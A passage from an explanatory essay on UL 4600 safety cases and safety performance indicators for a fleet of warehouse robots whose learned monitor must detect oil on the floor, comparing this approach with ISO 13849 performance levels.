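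This argument depends on neither channel having systematic errors, which is most of what a safety case for a learned detector would have to establish. Two image-based oil detectors would not meet that condition, because both would miss an oil film that is not visible in the image, however different their methods.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case depends on predictions about how a product will behave, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI by three elements:

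- **A metric**, whose value comes from measurement and not from theory.
- **A threshold** to compare it with.
- **A claim** in the safety case that the comparison supports or contradicts.

A figure such as "camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not yet a safety performance indicator (SPI), because it does not show whether 1% is good enough for that vehicle. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is normally not an SPI either, because no safety claim depends on it.

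If the metric breaches the threshold, the claim is false. But as Ratiu and colleagues note, a claim can also be false while every SPI attached to it stays within its threshold. For example, suppose a safety case claims that robots never drive onto the loading ramp, and the SPI is the number of ramp entries that the position sensors record, with a threshold of zero. One recorded entry would disprove the claim, but a year without any would not prove it, because a sensor might have been broken.

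Claims about rates need more care, because a single event may be within the permitted rate. If the safety case allows one incident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, Koopman and Kane advise checking the whole fleet's history to see whether an incident was the permitted one or part of a trend. For the same reason, a safety performance indicator (SPI) differs from a safety monitor. The robot's out-of-domain monitor has to act within a fraction of a second, whereas an SPI may breach its threshold only after a year of fleet data, and no single robot could do anything about the breach.

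Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of serious harm before it happens, for instance by counting missed detections on one sensor or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone and highly recommends comparing them with leading indicators, so that developers can correct leading indicators that predict badly. A leading indicator could count the out-of-domain monitor's alarms. If alarms rise from ten a day to thirty after the factory paints its floor, the robots are probably working in conditions that the engineers did not expect.

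A breach can occur without putting people in danger. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that a vehicle in service should never have an invalid safety argument, and that a breach should prompt an update to the argument before the risk becomes unreasonable. This works for claims about individual parts, where other safeguards leave a margin. If the detector misses more oil than claimed but the scanner can still stop the robot in time, the manufacturer can repair the safety case before anyone is hurt. If people depend on the detector alone, the same breach calls for slowing or stopping the fleet at once.

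### From claims to indicators

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) derives the measurements from the safety case. For each claim, engineers ask what could happen in service that would undermine it, then specify what to monitor, how to judge the result and what should trigger a response. In the paper's example, they count missed detections across the fleet to check the claim that an object detector meets its requirement, and they monitor vehicle changes to check the claim that the test vehicle represents the real one. For the example robot, monitoring vehicle changes would pick up a switch to harder tyres, which could lengthen the braking distance and invalidate the brake tests.

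Ratiu and colleagues address whether the safety performance indicators (SPIs) are good enough to keep the safety case valid. The three branches of their argument pattern require the developer to show that the SPIs cover the safety case sufficiently, that the company collects and analyses breaches in time, and that it responds adequately. Possible responses include lowering speeds, reducing the permitted area, withdrawing the whole fleet, and correcting the software, the training data or the safety case.

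Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven ways in which this argument could fail and propose "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures. One meta-SPI detects losses that occur without any breach of a lower-level indicator, which would mean that the leading indicators gave no warning. Another detects new breaches of an indicator that occur before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones. A third detects breaches that continue after the company has responded. These checks are sensible, but the first reveals a gap only after a loss. They describe the pattern as initial work and had not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

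Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, put numbers on the effect of an indicator. From r successes and s failures, they calculate three values that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

One example is a network that detects traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. That uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, so more uncertainty is added by hand to allow for doubts about the test data. During operation, periods without a breach increase belief in the claim, and a breach immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

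This method reacts quickly to a miss, but only if somebody can recognise it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues counted missed cones in a simulator, which records where every cone is. Nobody has such a record of the oil in a factory. If nobody notices the misses, the method will keep increasing confidence in the detector without justification.

### One claim and three indicators for the example robot

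Take the version of the robot that depends on its monitor to slow down for liquid. The safety case could make this claim:

> In automatic mode, the robot slows to 0.6 metres per second or less before its wheels reach a specified patch of liquid, and fails to do so for no more than one patch in 1,250.

A fleet of 500 robots working two shifts runs about 2 million hours a year. At one patch per 2,000 hours, the fleet meets about 1,000 patches, so a monitor exactly at the limit would fail 0.8 times a year on average.

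| Indicator | Kind | Breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| patches that the robot crossed too fast without an alarm, found only in later review | leading | three in a year, counted together with late reactions | recordings, cleaning records, wheel slip |
| patches that raised an alarm too late for the robot to slow down in time | leading | three in a year, counted together with missed patches | the robot's log |
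| collisions with a person after the robot failed to slow for liquid | lagging | one in a year | accident reports |

A monitor exactly at the limit would fail three or more times in less than 5% of years, so three failures in a year are strong evidence against the claim, though not proof. If one failure in twenty leads to a collision, the same monitor would cause a collision in about 4% of years. The thresholds would need to change if the factories were much wetter or drier than assumed.

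The first indicator should quickly show that a monitor is bad. A monitor that missed 5% of patches would miss 50 a year and reach the threshold in about three weeks, as long as someone found the misses.

### Finding misses in field data

Finding a monitor's misses takes data from trips that seemed normal, as well as reviews of its alarms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a BMW team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet, in which a car brings itself to a safe state. This can reveal needless or badly executed stops, but a car that does not detect that it has left its domain may not start such a manoeuvre, so the team would have nothing to review.

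The 500 robots each take ten images a second, or 288 million a day in total, which is too many for people to review. A random sample would contain hardly any images of liquid, so reviewers need clues that do not come from the detector. When a cleaner reports oil in an aisle, they can check the recordings of every robot that passed through beforehand. They can also look for mismatches between wheel speed and actual movement. If the wheels have slowed to 0.6 metres per second but the laser scanner shows the shelves still going past at 1.0, the robot is sliding.

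Wheel slip can even reveal conditions that nobody listed. Suppose a factory starts waxing its floor on Sunday nights. On Monday the monitor still passes its self-test, because the stored picture of oil has not changed, and the robot still slows for a staged spill. Nobody tests with wax because nobody has thought of it. After a few weeks, however, the records show a cluster of slips on Monday mornings. The manufacturer can then measure braking on wax, add wax to the specified conditions, and lower the robots' speed in the meantime. The data came too late to prevent the first slips, but no on-board test would have revealed the problem.

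Reviewers will also miss some of the monitor's failures. If the monitor fails for one patch in 125, ten times the limit, and reviewers find a quarter of the failures, they will find two of the eight in an average year, which is below the threshold. The manufacturer can estimate how many failures reviewers overlook by mixing in recordings of staged spills with the alarms removed. If reviewers find only 15 of 60, the manufacturer should assume about four real misses for each one found. Even this estimate could be too optimistic, because real films may be harder to see than staged ones.

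### Safety case or rated level

A performance level and a safety case differ most in who decides what is good enough. For a performance level, a standards committee has fixed the failure limits, and the risk assessment determines which limit applies. Under UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen explain, whoever writes the safety case must define what "safe" means and then show that the product achieves it. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, must check the result, mainly for completeness and traceability. The developer's own experts carry out the detailed technical assessment, and conformance does not earn a certificate.

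This lets a motivated manufacturer decide that one missed patch in 20 is acceptable, argue the point well and get a colleague's approval. The limit for PL d is the same for everyone and predates the product, so a manufacturer cannot relax it after poor test results. The difference is smaller in practice, because machine builders may also assess most machinery themselves and have some discretion over the required level. Even so, an outsider can challenge a wrong failure rate much more easily than a persuasive argument.

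A level is also easier to reuse than a safety case. An integrator who buys a rated scanner and a rated brake controller can add up their failure frequencies without knowing how either works, as long as the parts suit the application. A safety case applies to a particular use and environment. An integrator who moves the example robot from a car plant to a bakery can keep the structure of the argument and the evidence about the hardware, but has to replace the evidence about floors, liquids and light. The assessor's report may not help much, because it states how far the product conforms to UL 4600 without revealing the safety case.

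The argument for a safety case is that a performance level can precisely measure the wrong risk. The PL d calculation leaves out the oil films that a detector with no faults still misses, which account for nearly all the danger in the example. A safety case has to address those misses, as well as exits from the domain, dangerous stops and changes after delivery, and its indicators can reveal that the manufacturer's claims are wrong. A company that publishes a 5% miss rate, explains what protects people from those misses and looks for more of them in service tells a buyer more than one that advertises a "PL d monitor".

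A machinery assessor still can't accept a safety case in place of a performance level that a standard requires. If ISO 3691-4 requires PL d, a robot without it does not conform, however good the argument. Machinery standards are voluntary in the European Union, so the manufacturer could try to show by other means that the robot meets the law. A good safety case would help, but the manufacturer would have to convince an assessor without an agreed limit to refer to. A performance level can't replace a safety case either, because it covers one function and a UL 4600 safety case must cover the whole product.

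UL 4600 can be used alongside ISO 13849 because it allows a safety case to draw on different functional safety standards for different parts of a system. Haxthausen and colleagues apply existing railway standards to their train's conventional control and braking functions, and UL 4600 to its learned perception. On the redesigned robot, the scanner's stop would have PL d under ISO 13849, and the safety case would cite that rating as evidence. The safety case would also explain what the detector adds, how often it misses, and why people are safe enough when it does.
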